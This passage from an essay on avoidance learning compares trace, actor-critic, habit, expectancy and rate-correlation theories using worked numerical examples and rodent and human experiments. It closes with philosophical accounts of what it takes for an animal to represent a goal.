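Let a shock be worth −1 and safety 0, let both learning rates be 0.5, and let every stored number start at 0. The situation after each trial is also worth 0 throughout. Suppose that the rat stays during the tone twice and then starts to cross:

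| Trial | Response | Surprise | Value of the tone | Preference for staying | Preference for crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stays | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | stays | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | crosses | +0.75 | −0.375 | −0.75 | +0.375 |
| 4 | crosses | +0.375 | −0.188 | −0.75 | +0.563 |
| 5 | crosses | +0.188 | −0.094 | −0.75 | +0.656 |
| many more | crosses | near 0 | near 0 | −0.75 | near +0.75 |

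On the third trial, the rat crosses and receives no shock. The tone had acquired a value of −0.75 and the outcome is worth 0, so the surprise is +0.75, which corresponds to Mowrer's relief. The missing shock can strengthen crossing because the critic has already assigned the tone a negative value. The absence of a shock during a nap has no such effect because nothing bad was expected.

The tone's value, which stands for fear, then returns towards 0, as it should when the tone keeps occurring without shock. The preference for crossing does not weaken with it, because that preference changes only when there is a surprise, and once the tone's value is about 0, a safe crossing is not surprising. The rat learns to cross through fear but can keep crossing without it. This solves Hull's problem and fits the dogs that kept jumping and the rats that became less afraid as they improved.

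This view also predicts that relief alone should be able to build up avoidance after the last shock. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes rodents that received inescapable shocks about ten seconds after a light. The experimenters then opened the way to the other side and switched off the shocks at the same time. Over the next 20 trials, the animals still became quicker to avoid, although there were no longer any shocks to prevent. They continued to avoid for many more trials, but by about trial 270 they were staying past the time when the shock used to come.

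The simple version in the table would never reach that point. If the shock stopped after trial 5 and the rat then happened to stay, the surprise would be only +0.094. Further safe stays could raise the preference for staying by no more than 0.094 in total, since the tone would by then be worth 0, and the rat would still strongly prefer to cross. The simulation in *Computation in Psychotherapy* changes this by adding a small penalty for jumping. Crossing is then slightly worse than staying when no shock comes, so an occasional stay produces a positive surprise, the crossings after it produce small negative ones, and avoidance slowly declines.

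Actor-critic models can also include safety signals. Catherine Myers and others had used such a model for rats that pressed a lever to avoid shock, and *Using signals associated with safety in avoidance learning* extends it to a signal that came on during the safe interval between trials. Leaving this signal out had made female rats, but not males, give up avoidance faster once the shocks stopped. Changing just two of the model's parameters reproduced this sex difference. This is encouraging, but two adjustable parameters can fit many patterns, and the new predictions about how long the signal should last would be a better test.

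### Whether a stored value is already a goal

The actor-critic may seem to be more than a pure trace theory. *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* describes the model as combining parts of Mowrer's theory with parts of expectancy theory, on which animals choose responses by the outcomes they expect. The critic's number also concerns the future. It can be wrong, as −0.75 is when the shock generator breaks, and the possibility of error is one mark of a representation.

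But the number represents very little. Like any model-free value, it does not record which harm the rat met. The preference for crossing contains even less information, because either relief or food could have brought it to +0.75. The critic therefore anticipates harm in a minimal way, but neither number represents a particular outcome, so neither is a goal representation.

In *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, a review of work on habits, Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) warn that the claim that goals are necessary becomes irrefutable if researchers can always suppose a hidden goal behind a response. They also reject the idea that behaviour must be either wholly goal-directed or wholly impervious to goals, and would rather find out when each kind of control takes over. Defining a goal so broadly that any stored value counts would make the claim irrefutable in the same way. The same complaint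 applied to hidden fear.

### Habits that store no values

A habit in the older sense needs no values at all. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, built a model of that older idea, in which doing something in a situation is enough to make doing it there again more likely. For the rat, the rule could be:

new habit strength = old strength + learning rate × (1 if the rat made the response, otherwise 0 − old strength)

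This rule applies the subtraction in both cases. With a learning rate of 0.5, three crossings in a row raise the strength of the link from tone to crossing from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The rule has no term for shock or safety, so a crossing that ended in a shock would strengthen the habit as much as one that ended in quiet. In the actor-critic, a crossing that ended in a shock would weaken the preference for crossing.

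A habit strengthened only by repetition can't produce avoidance by itself. A rat that starts out freezing would just become more likely to freeze, which may be what happens to the quarter or so of rats that never learn. Some process sensitive to outcomes must first make the rat cross often enough for crossing to become a habit. In a related chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out that Thorndike, Hull and William James conceived of habit in ways that fit poorly with model-free learning, and that a habit of pure repetition may need no reinforcement learning at all.

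Some evidence from people supports this. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often people made a response separately from how much it earned them. Responses made more often in training were stronger habits at test, and this kind of habit was largely unrelated to the measures based on value. The tasks did not involve avoiding harm, so the result supports the mechanism more than its role in avoidance.

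*Hierarchical Action Control* challenges the view that habits do not depend on the value of their reward, using rats that learned two sequences of responses, each for a different reward. The single responses seemed habitual, since they no longer depended on the reward's value or on whether they produced it. But the rats made a whole sequence less often when its own reward had lost value. If habits are only chunks of repeated movement, that loss of value should not have affected the sequence either. Defenders of the view could answer that the sequences had not yet become habits, but they would then need an independent way to tell when a sequence has become one.

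The brain may contain a teaching signal for this kind of learning. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained thirsty mice to go to a left or right port depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. They recorded dopamine, a chemical messenger that adjusts connections between neurons, in two parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. In the ventral striatum, dopamine reflected the difference between the reward the mice received and the reward they expected. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine accompanied movements toward the side opposite the recording site, and it shrank as the mice came to make the same movement reliably after the same sound. It rose again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, but it did not respond when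 the reward was larger or smaller than usual.

Greenstreet and colleagues interpret this as an action prediction error, the difference between what the mouse does and what it was likely to do. If a mouse has a 20% tendency to go left and goes left, the error is 0.8. If the tendency is 90%, the error is 0.1. To test whether the signal drives learning, they triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made their choices. This did not change the current choice, but over the session the mice became more inclined to repeat it after similar sounds. The same stimulation neither attracted nor repelled them in a place-preference test.

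In simulations, a learner with only the value-free signal kept choosing at random. A learner with only reward surprise learned the task, and one with both signals learned it faster. Similarly, switching off neurons in the tail had little effect on the mice's choices early on, but began to affect them consistently once the mice were right more than about 65% of the time. So there is now good evidence that a mammal's brain can first learn a response for its results and later store it in a form that doesn't depend on them.

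These mice were working for water, so it is uncertain whether the finding extends to avoidance. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the same region rises in response to threats such as puffs of air, and also when mice begin to avoid. Greenstreet and colleagues saw responses to threat there in the same mice. Separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the threat signal and the action prediction error, but nobody has shown that action prediction errors turn avoidance into a habit.

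### Dopamine and the learned value of safety

If dopamine signaled the critic's prediction error, it should dip when the tone begins, because the tone predicts something bad, and the dip should shrink as the rat masters the task. Dopamine should also rise at the first successful crossings, then rise less and less at later ones. The recordings match these predictions only in part.

Eric Dolan (2025), in *Neuroscientists challenge “dopamine detox” trend with evidence from avoidance learning*, reports on an experiment by Gabriela Lopez and colleagues, who gave mice a five-second warning and let them avoid a shock by changing compartments. They recorded dopamine in two parts of the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. In the core, dopamine fell at the warning, as the model predicts, but the fall grew larger as the mice improved. In the ventromedial shell, the response to the warning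 did fade as the mice mastered the task, but that response was a rise in dopamine. When the experimenters made the shock unavoidable, both areas returned to their earlier patterns, so these signals depend on whether the animal has control as well as on the warning.

In *Characterization of Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine Dynamics during Positive and Negative Operant Reinforcement*, Chow, Pilz and colleagues (2026) trained rats to press a lever to avoid or end shock. In these rats, too, dopamine in the core fell at the warning, and it fell again when the lever appeared, although the lever was their means of safety. Chow and colleagues note that three earlier studies of rats pressing to avoid shock had found increases. Differences in procedure may explain the conflict, but for now, resting a theory of avoidance on the direction of this one signal is risky.

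Dopamine may not be limited to value. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) let rats learn that one neutral cue followed another before either had any connection with reward. Dopamine in the striatum tracked errors in these neutral predictions too. Such a signal could help an animal learn what leads to what. A goal-directed animal needs this information, which value alone doesn't include.

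*Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* proposes that the pleasantness of relief can stand in for the dopamine surprise when an expected harm doesn't come. In *A synaptic mechanism for encoding the learned value of action-derived safety*, Macdonald, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained mice to cross a low hurdle during a warning to prevent a foot shock. Nerve fibres that run from the paraventricular thalamus, near the middle of the brain, to the accumbens became active when a mouse succeeded, and this activity grew over five days of training. When the experimenters silenced the fibres with light just after each success, the mice avoided the shock less often, and this continued on a sixth day without the light.

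In the worked example, the surprise at a safe crossing shrinks with practice, so a signal that grows over days looks more like safety gaining a value of its own than like that surprise. The example held this value at 0, whereas safety-signal theory would predict that it becomes positive. Dopamine at the moment of success also seemed to grow with training, although the overall change across days was not statistically significant. Silencing the fibres on one side reduced the dopamine response without changing how often the mice avoided.

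Macdonald and colleagues conclude that the pathway gives safety its value and does not teach the mouse what crossing achieves. The conclusion leans on a learning model, which the 2025 preprint by Macdonald and colleagues sets out:

new probability of avoiding = old probability + L × (R − old probability)

L determines how fast avoidance changes, and R is the level at which it settles. Macdonald and colleagues call R the value of safety. Silencing lowered R (*p* = 0.045) but had no significant effect on L (*p* = 0.10) in seven mice compared with eight controls. With groups this small, the difference between those two results is slight. Tired or distracted mice would also settle at a lower R, so the drop may not reflect a lower value of safety.

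A second experiment makes the interpretation more convincing. Mice with their heads held still ran on a wheel to prevent a puff of air. The required distance started at 25 centimetres and rose in steps of five. Silencing the fibres made 13 mice give up at shorter distances, while the light had no such effect on ten controls. The mice had already learned that running prevented the puff, so silencing seems to have reduced their willingness to work for safety.

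The mice also avoided about half as much after a session in which a barrier blocked them from crossing and the warning came without shock. The activity when they succeeded fell too. Macdonald and colleagues treat this as a sign that the activity reflects value and not a fixed stimulus-response link. But the mice heard the warning without shock during that session, so a model-free critic could have revised the warning's value directly. In the later tests, crossing also no longer ended the warning, which by Mowrer's theory would be enough to reduce crossing.

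Macdonald and colleagues located a trace, among other things. Training strengthened the connections from the thalamic fibres to a particular kind of cell in the accumbens, compared with yoked controls. Deleting a gene needed for this strengthening reduced avoidance, and in the model it again lowered R and left L unchanged. These experiments cannot settle whether the trace stores only how good it is to have crossed or also contributes to a representation of what crossing brings. Avoidance also does not always depend on the accumbens. *Role of the Nucleus Accumbens in Signaled Avoidance Actions* found that the accumbens was active while mice avoided at a signal but was not necessary for them to do so. The value stored there may affect how hard an animal will work to stay safe more than whether it can respond to the warning.

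## The view that avoidance is guided by an expected harm

A stored value can make a rat cross without any record of what crossing prevents, but Edward Tolman thought that animals do keep such a record. In his 1932 theory, a rat learns expectations, each of which links a situation and an action to the action's outcome. Reward and punishment affect how the rat uses its expectations, but it can form them without either.

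In 1948 Tolman described experiments on avoidance by Bradford Hudson. Hungry rats ate from a cup mounted on a striped panel, and each got a single shock from the cup. Days or weeks later, they usually kept away from the stripes, and some piled sawdust over them. Hudson noticed that the rats seemed to look around just after the shock, so for other rats he made the stripes and the cup drop out of sight at the moment the shock came. The next day, many of these rats did not avoid the stripes, although they had seen them right up to the shock. Tolman took this to mean that a rat has to find out what hurt it.

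Descartes's mechanism can't explain the burying, because it only restarts an old reaction, and rats don't pile up sawdust at the moment of a shock. But rats bury other threatening objects too, and the stripes may have triggered an inborn defence. The rats probably expected harm from the stripes, but it is much less clear whether they knew what burying would achieve.

### Two expectations and a preference

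In 1973, Martin Seligman and James Johnston developed a full theory of avoidance based on expectations. As Krypotos and colleagues summarise it, the animal expects a shock if it does not respond and no shock if it does, and it prefers no shock. The theory also has an emotional part, in which the warning signal comes to evoke fear through Pavlovian learning, but the animal responds because of its expectations and preference.

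Seligman's earlier work with Steven Maier had used a similar pair of quantities. *From helplessness to controllability* explains that they argued animals learn a contingency, made up of the probability of an outcome if the animal acts and the probability if it doesn't. They rejected the behaviourist idea that learning depends only on how often an outcome follows an act. For a trained rat in the two-compartment box, the probability of shock is 0 if it crosses and 1 if it stays. If the two were equal, crossing would make no difference, and Maier and Seligman thought that animals given inescapable shocks learn that their actions make no difference.

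This view removes the puzzle of how a shock that doesn't happen can cause behaviour. The rat crosses because it now expects a shock if it stays, and the absence of shock matters because it differs from that expectation. Neither a safety signal nor a fall in fear has to strengthen the crossing response.

A model-based learner can put the theory into numbers. Suppose that the rat stores "stay leads to shock" and "cross leads to safety", that a shock is worth −1 and safety 0, and that crossing costs 0.1 in effort. When the tone sounds, the rat works out what each action is worth:

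| | Value of staying | Value of crossing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | −1 | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 | cross |
| After the shock has become harmless elsewhere | 0 | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 | stay |

In the second row, the rat still believes that staying leads to shock, but it has learned elsewhere that the shock no longer hurts, so it should stop crossing at the next tone. A real rat might not stop completely, but it should cross less straight away. A rat that acts on a stored preference, like the one in the actor-critic example, should keep crossing.

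If the experimenter switches the shock off instead, the rat still crosses, expects safety and gets it. It could discover that staying is now safe only by staying, which it has no reason to do. Seligman and Johnston could therefore explain why Solomon's dogs kept jumping for hundreds of trials without assuming that the dogs were still afraid. The actor-critic also keeps crossing after the shocks stop, so this persistence doesn't favor either theory.

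If anything, the expectancy theory predicts more persistent avoidance than is observed. A rat that always crosses should keep crossing forever, but the rodents that *Computation in Psychotherapy* describes eventually stopped avoiding in time. Occasional lapses could explain this by showing the animals that staying is safe, as could gradual forgetting of the shock.

### When the animal cannot cross

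Blocking the way across forces the rat to stay and find out what happens. Suppose it starts out certain of a shock and halves its estimate after every tone that ends without one. Its expected probability of shock falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and then 0.0625. If crossing is as bad for the rat as a 0.1 probability of shock, it is worthwhile only while the expected probability is higher than that. After four blocked trials, the rat should therefore stop trying to cross, even if the way is open again.

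Experiments broadly support this prediction. Krypotos and colleagues report that avoidance falls when animals get the signal without shock and are prevented from responding, but tends to persist if they remain free to respond. Therapists use the same method, called response prevention, to treat compulsions. In the simple actor-critic, blocking the response would have little effect on a well-practised rat, because staying put without being shocked would hardly surprise it. However, a blocked rat can also learn to do something else during the tone, such as standing still, which could later compete with crossing, so less crossing after blocking doesn't necessarily mean the rat has revised an expectation.

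In the dogs that kept jumping, fear seemed to be extinguished, but it came back when Solomon and his colleagues prevented them from jumping. Krypotos and colleagues note that Seligman and Johnston's theory could not explain this because it did not connect fear with expectation.

Solomon, Kamin and Wynne also tried shocking dogs for jumping. Most of these dogs kept jumping, and they tended to jump faster. If an animal jumps to avoid shock, it should stop when jumping brings shock. The expectancy theory can partly explain why the dogs continued. A dog that still expects a longer or worse shock for staying may prefer a brief one on the far side, and if it always jumps, it never learns that its expectation is wrong. But this doesn't explain why it would jump faster. Added fear explains that better, which suggests that fear contributes to avoidance rather than only accompanying it.

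### What people expect when they avoid

Peter Lovibond extended the theory to people in 2006 and filled a gap in it with his expectancy model, which proposed that expecting harm itself produces fear. Someone who can press a button to cancel a shock expects no shock and is fairly calm, but if the button is taken away, they expect the shock again and become afraid. Lovibond also held that people learn all of this as explicit knowledge, as propositions such as "the red light means a shock unless I press".

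An experiment by Lovibond and colleagues confirmed the return of fear. *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* built on it by adding a period in which no shocks came and people could not click the button that had cancelled them. Fear rose sharply and then faded, but many people went back to clicking when the button became available again.

The participants might well have kept clicking out of caution rather than habit, even though they had just learned that not clicking was safe, because clicking took almost no effort. If the value for effort in the worked example were 0.001 instead of 0.1, avoidance would be worthwhile whenever the person thought the chance of a shock was greater than one in a thousand. Experimenters who want to show that avoidance doesn't depend on its expected outcome should therefore use a response that takes enough effort that people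 would stop if they thought it was unnecessary.

In *A dimensional measure of safety behavior*, people could avoid to different degrees and were offered a reward that competed with avoiding. The reward made them avoid less. The less they avoided, the more their expectation of the aversive event and their sweating rose at the danger cue compared with the safe cue, as Lovibond's model predicts. People who still avoided more at the end of a phase without the aversive event showed a larger rise in expectation on the next test, as if avoiding had protected the expectation from being disproved. Sweating showed no such effect, so this last result is based only on what people reported.

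People also report both of Seligman and Johnston's expectations. In *Examining the effect of stress on the flexible updating of avoidance responses*, 61 people learned to prevent an unpleasant sound and did so on about 92% of danger trials. When asked how much they would expect the sound if they did not respond, a stressed group gave an average rating of 77 and a control group 80, compared with 11 and 7 for a safe cue. Participants also rated their response as highly effective. These ratings show that people have both expectations, but a person who has them could still press out of habit.

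Jan De Houwer and colleagues studied how this knowledge is organised. Krypotos and colleagues describe an experiment in which one key prevented the shock that followed signal A and another key prevented the shock that followed signal B. People expected shock less when they could use the right key, even after some presses of the first key had led to shock. If people had learned only that the key means safety, those presses should have weakened the effect. De Houwer suggested that people instead take a press to mean that the usual connection between signal and shock is suspended. The way people treated new combinations of signals and keys also seemed to support this view, but later work found a simpler explanation for those results.

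Declercq and De Houwer (2009), in *Evidence for a Hierarchical Structure Underlying Avoidance Behavior*, gave people a single response that had different effects depending on the warning signal. People learned which signals it worked after and used it accordingly. One general belief about the response could not have guided them, because its usefulness depended on the signal. But separate stimulus-response links for each signal could produce the same choices, so the experiment is better evidence about the structure of people's knowledge than about the absence of habits.

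### Apparent habits that may serve a goal

De Houwer, Agnes Moors and colleagues have gone further and argued that goal-directed processes explain most behaviour that looks habitual. Moors and De Houwer think that people can weigh outcomes quickly, effortlessly and without noticing, and that people normally select actions this way. They reject the assumption, held by many psychologists, that goal-directed action must be slow and deliberate and that anything quick and effortless must therefore be a habit.

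They also question what it means when a response continues after its outcome has lost value. A person who keeps pressing a key that prevents a sound that no longer bothers them may want to respond fast, may be doing what they think the experimenter wants, or may have failed, under time pressure, to recall that the sound is now harmless. In each case the person still acts on the value of some outcome, though not on the sound's new value.

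This is a useful warning for anyone who infers a habit from persistence, but Wood and colleagues object that one can always suppose a hidden goal. Researchers can test the claim by naming the other goal in advance and changing it as well. If the person wants to respond fast, for example, then removing any benefit from speed should stop the pressing. There is also positive evidence for habits, such as the value-free teaching signal that Greenstreet and colleagues found in mice. De Houwer and Moors's claim is mainly about people, but the mouse evidence makes it harder to believe that habits are rare in mammals generally.

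### What an expectation leaves unexplained

If an animal knows that a response prevents shock, it should make that response, whatever it is. Yet rats learn to avoid shock much faster by running in a wheel than by rearing up in it. Robert Bolles explained this in 1970 by proposing that a frightened animal is limited at first to its species' natural defences, such as fleeing, freezing and fighting. According to Krypotos and colleagues, Seligman and Johnston recognised that their own theory wrongly treated all avoidance responses as equivalent. A defender could reply that the rat must rear before it can learn what rearing does, and that frightened rats rarely rear. That seems right, but it means that the rat's expectations explain only the later part of the learning.

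Some avoidance also appears without any knowledge that it works. *Avoided by Association* points out that avoidance can be established without explicit omission of the harm. For example, the people who were quicker to avoid a shape that had preceded shock prevented nothing by moving.

Invertebrates raise a further difficulty for applying the theory to all animals. According to *Problems of Teaching the Behaviorist Perspective in the Cognitive Revolution*, honey bees quickly learn to fly off a target at a cue that signals shock. But when they leave in time, the cue no longer comes with shock, and they begin to stay. Hull feared that a purely Pavlovian avoider would do exactly this, and a bee that expects a shock for staying should not. The same paper argues that a cognitive account predicts poor performance once the avoidance response stops being effective, whereas invertebrates go on responding.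 This second argument is weaker, because an animal that thinks staying is worse may have good reason to go on, like the dogs that Solomon shocked for jumping.

### Avoidance as a correlation between rates

In the worked example, a tone signals when the rat has to choose. Free-operant avoidance has no such signal, and Omar Perez and Anthony Dickinson think that models built around separate trials explain this procedure poorly. Suppose that every press postpones the next shock by 20 seconds and the rat presses every ten seconds. It never gets a shock. A model that compares the second after a press with a second without one finds no difference, because no shock occurs in either. The modeller can include the time since the last press in the model's description of the situation, or make the model predict further ahead, but then much of the explanation depends on these choices.

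Perez and Dickinson also drew on studies of animals working for food. On a ratio schedule, food comes after a certain number of presses, so pressing faster brings more food. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, so extra presses bring little. Animals tend to press faster on ratio schedules even when the experimenter matches the chance that any one press will produce food. A learner that knew only this chance should press at the same rate on both schedules. But interval schedules also reward long pauses, which may explain part of the difference.

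They proposed in 2020 that two systems control free-operant behaviour for reward, and extended the theory to avoidance in *Dual-System Free-Operant Avoidance* (2024), which appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: Animal Learning and Cognition*. The goal-directed system keeps a memory of recent stretches of time and tracks how the rate of responding and the rate of the outcome vary together. In simplified form:

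goal-directed drive = correlation between response rate and shock rate × value of shock

Suppose a rat remembers four one-minute stretches in which it pressed 0, 2, 4 and 6 times and received 9, 7, 5 and 3 shocks. Shocks fell steadily as pressing rose, so the correlation is −1. Multiplying this by the value of a shock, also −1, gives a drive of +1 towards pressing. With food, both numbers would be positive and the result would be the same. If the shock became harmless, its value and the drive would both drop to 0 at once. The rat would then behave like the model-based rat in the box, although it has never worked out what any single press does.

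The other system is a habit system that learns from prediction errors. The sensations of responding act as safety signals and strengthen the habit. They have the same role in the trace theories, but here they explain only part of the behaviour.

It also suggests why practice should turn avoidance into a habit. A practised rat presses at a steady rate, so its memory contains little variation that it could use to detect a correlation. The goal-directed drive then weakens, while the habit remains. This would fit the finding that male rats became insensitive to the value of a safety signal after overtraining, although that experiment used a different procedure.

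Herrnstein and Hineline's rats, which pressed to lower the overall rate of random shocks, fit this theory well. Gardner's rats are harder for it to explain, because they pressed to delay shocks even though pressing increased the total number. If the rats' memory were long enough, the correlation between pressing and shock would be positive, and multiplying it by −1 would give a drive against pressing. Either the habit was strong enough to overcome this drive, or the rats' memory was too short to connect the extra shocks with their presses.

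A 1964 experiment by Bolles and Popp raises the opposite problem. They changed Sidman's procedure so that some presses could delay only the shock after the next scheduled one. None of their rats learned to avoid, even though pressing could still have lowered the rate of shocks. Perhaps they pressed too seldom for a correlation to emerge. But rats may instead learn from a press only if it brings some immediate relief, in which case the rate of shocks matters less than Perez and Dickinson suppose.

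### Six kinds of defence

If expectations, habits and inborn defences all contribute, it may be a mistake to look for one explanation of avoidance. Joseph LeDoux and Nathaniel Daw proposed in 2018 that mammals have six kinds of defensive behaviour:

| Kind | What produces it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | An inborn connection from stimulus to muscles | Startling at a loud noise |
| Fixed reaction | An inborn pattern involving much of the body | Freezing at a predator, or at a tone that has preceded shock |
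| Habit | A learned stimulus-response link | Crossing that continues without evidence that staying would bring harm |
| Action–outcome behaviour | Direct experience of what the action achieves | Crossing because crossing has prevented shock |
| Nonconscious deliberation | Working out an outcome from a map or other knowledge | Planning a new route around a danger |
| Conscious deliberation | Working out an outcome with awareness | Noticing threatening strangers on a dark street and deciding to go another way |

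In this scheme, stimuli trigger reflexes, fixed reactions and habits, while the other three kinds of behaviour are goal-directed. LeDoux and Daw separate deliberation from action–outcome behaviour because an animal sometimes has to do something it has never tried. In their example, someone who has always escaped danger by running is trapped on a riverbank and may decide to swim, although swimming has never saved them. LeDoux and Daw give conscious fear a considerable role only in conscious deliberation. They also find it plausible that slow deliberation suits an animal that is still fairly safe, while simpler reactions take over as the danger gets closer.

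They think the old debate went wrong partly because researchers lacked the modern idea of a habit. Researchers saw avoidance continue after fear of the signal had been extinguished and concluded that it could not be goal-directed. But many of those animals had been trained so much that their avoidance may have become a habit. If so, we can learn little about why the dogs first jumped from the fact that they kept jumping for hundreds of trials.

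A theory that allows both goal-directed action and habit can seem to fit any result. If a rat stops crossing when the shock loses its value, its behavior is classified as goal-directed, and if it keeps crossing, as a habit. Classifying results afterward doesn't predict them. The amount of training alone doesn't predict which result will occur either, as Bouton's work with food showed.

The rate-correlation theory is easier to refute. A test that holds the amount of practice constant would compare two rats that have pressed equally often and avoided equally many shocks. One pressed at a steady rate, while the other's rate varied, with fewer shocks when it pressed faster and more when it pressed slower. If the shock then loses its value, the theory implies that the second rat should cut back more in its next session, before it receives another shock. If both rats cut back equally, or the steady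 rat cut back more, that would be evidence against the theory. Explaining the result by a stronger habit in one rat would require separate evidence for that habit.

Experiments can also test some of the distinctions between LeDoux and Daw's categories. Suppose a rat knows only that crossing by its usual door prevents shock. If the experimenter closes that door and opens another to the same safe place, the rat should have to learn again. A rat that can work out routes from a map of the box should use the new door at the first tone. No comparable test would show whether a rat deliberates consciously, so experiments on rats could in practice distinguish at most five kinds of behaviour within the scheme.

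## What would count as representing a goal

Philosophers and psychologists set very different standards for representing a goal, ranging from one that a thermostat just about meets to one that no animal without language meets. Even if researchers could trace the signal from a trained rat's ear to its legs in the two-compartment box, and knew exactly what experience had changed along the way, they might still disagree about whether the rat represents a goal. Someone who says that learned avoidance needs a represented goal could therefore be making a bold claim about rats or just using a loose definition of "represented goal."

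*GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, separates three ways of studying goals: by what an individual pursues, with or without awareness; by how the pursuit feels; and by how an observer makes sense of behaviour by attributing goals to it. This section leaves the feeling aside, since a rat might have a goal without feeling anything. The rival standards for representing a goal differ mainly in whether they start from the observer or from what happens inside the animal.

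### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a strategy for predicting what something will do. The observer assumes that it is rational, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purposes, and predicts that it will act on them. Dennett holds that if this works reliably across many situations, the thing really has those beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them than being predictable in this way. Researchers have since tried to turn this idea into formal measures for artificial agents.

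The strategy works well for a trained rat. If we assume that the rat wants to avoid shock and believes that crossing prevents it, we predict that the rat will cross at the tone, and it does. The strategy also works for a rat that runs on a stimulus-response link, as long as the box works as it did in training. But if the rat learned somewhere else that the shock had become harmless, we would predict that it stops crossing, and a rat running on the link would keep crossing. So even by Dennett's standard, the rat that knows what crossing does is the better candidate for having a goal, although he treats the difference as one of degree.

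Dennett was willing to put a thermostat at the bottom of the scale, but not a lectern. We could say that a lectern wants to stay in the middle of the room and believes it is already there. This would correctly predict that it stays put, but we could predict that without attributing beliefs or desires to it.

Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, describes how Dennett later argued that even human thoughts get their content from evolution. Roughly, we can't say what a mental state is about without knowing what it is for, which evolution determines. Dennett took this idea from Ruth Millikan, who built a theory of representation on it.

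### What an inner state is for

In Millikan's theory, a thing's function is whatever its predecessors did that explains why it exists now. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts. An inner state represents whatever has to be true for the state to do its job in the way that worked before.

*Two kinds of purposive action* illustrates this with Ashwin, who buys Sarah lilies to cheer her up. Suppose such gifts have worked in the past because the recipients liked lilies. Then, in simplified form, Millikan can say that the state that makes Ashwin buy the flowers is the belief that Sarah likes lilies. On this account, the state counts as that belief because of how the rest of the system uses it, not because of what produced it.

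The tone produces a state in the rat's brain that makes it cross to the other side. Crossing has helped in the past because a shock was coming, so by the same reasoning, the state represents a coming shock. It can be wrong, for example when the shock generator is broken.

In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), Millikan argued that the simplest representations describe and direct at once. A hen's food call signals to her chicks that there is food and brings them to it. A rat with only a stimulus-response link would have a state of this kind, meaning both "shock coming" and "cross". But crossing is a response rather than an outcome such as safety, which is what a goal would be. The rat represents safety only if we describe rather generously what the state is supposed to bring about. Millikan thought it was a more advanced ability to represent facts and goals separately and combine them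 to decide what to do.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske wanted the content of a state to explain why that state controls movement. He began with indication, as when tree rings indicate a tree's age. The rings don't represent anything to the tree, because what they indicate doesn't affect what the tree does. In an animal that learns, what a state indicates can affect what the animal does. One of Dretske's examples is a bird that eats a butterfly, vomits, and then avoids similar butterflies. Some inner state of the bird indicates butterflies of that kind, and learning gave this state control over the bird's movements because of what it indicates. The bird will now also avoid harmless butterflies that look the same, which Dretske could count as a mistake.

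The rat with a stimulus-response link meets this standard, at least for representing danger. A thermostat doesn't, because the connection between its temperature sensor and the heating came from an engineer, not from learning.

Dretske explained desire separately. Roughly, a state is a desire for an outcome if it makes that outcome rewarding, as hunger makes food rewarding. By this standard, Mowrer's frightened rat wants relief, because its fear makes relief strengthen the response. But relief could strengthen the response during training even if the rat has no state that represents relief when it later hears the tone.

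Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) begins with systems that succeed at a task. They produce the same result in varied circumstances, and they do so because evolution favored that result, learning reinforced it, or it helped them survive. Their inner states are representations if the states' relations to the world explain how the systems succeed. One such relation is correlation, as when the rat's inner response to the tone correlates with a coming shock. Another is shared structure, as when places on a map are arranged like the places in a town.

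Shea's approach is useful because it lets us ask what each state represents, not just whether the animal represents anything. The state in the stimulus-response rat correlates with danger. A stored value of −0.75 correlates with how badly things have tended to go after the tone. Only a rat that stores what its actions lead to has internal links structured like those between crossing or staying and their outcomes.

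### Reaching a goal without representing it

The ethologist David McFarland used narrower terms in *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), a debate with philosophers. A system achieves a goal if it can recognise the goal on arrival, even though its surroundings mostly determine how it gets there, as with a rat that runs about at random and stops once it feels safe. A system seeks a goal if it is built to reach it without representing it, like a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. McFarland reserved the term "goal-directed" for systems in which an explicit representation of the goal helps to direct behaviour.

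McFarland's criterion is less demanding than it sounds. The stimulus-response rat fails it, but a thermostat arguably meets it, because the device compares the actual temperature with a setting that represents the target temperature. The criterion concerns how a system controls its behaviour, and even a very simple system can do that in the required way.

McFarland doubted that represented goals often guide animals' behaviour. An animal has to keep trading one activity against another, such as feeding against watching for predators, and he thought it would waste effort if a goal controlled its behaviour until the animal reached it. But a model-based learner can represent safety, weigh it against the effort of crossing to reach it, and give up when crossing takes too much effort. McFarland's argument therefore counts more against goals that control behaviour until they are reached than against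 represented goals in general.

### A belief and a desire

According to Allen, Cecilia Heyes criticised Dennett for giving scientists too few experiments to do. In 1990, she and Anthony Dickinson proposed a standard that experiments could test. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) restates it: we should explain an animal's action as intentional only if there is evidence that a belief about what the action causes and a desire for that result interact rationally to produce it.

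"Intentional" here has its philosophical meaning of being about something. As Allen explains, a person can want to ride a unicorn but can't ride one, because there are no unicorns. Similarly, an avoided shock never happens, but a rat could still have a belief about it.

Representing a goal requires both a belief and a desire. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, points out that neither can help explain behaviour without the other. Neuroscientists have adopted much the same two requirements for goal-directed action, for example in *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*.

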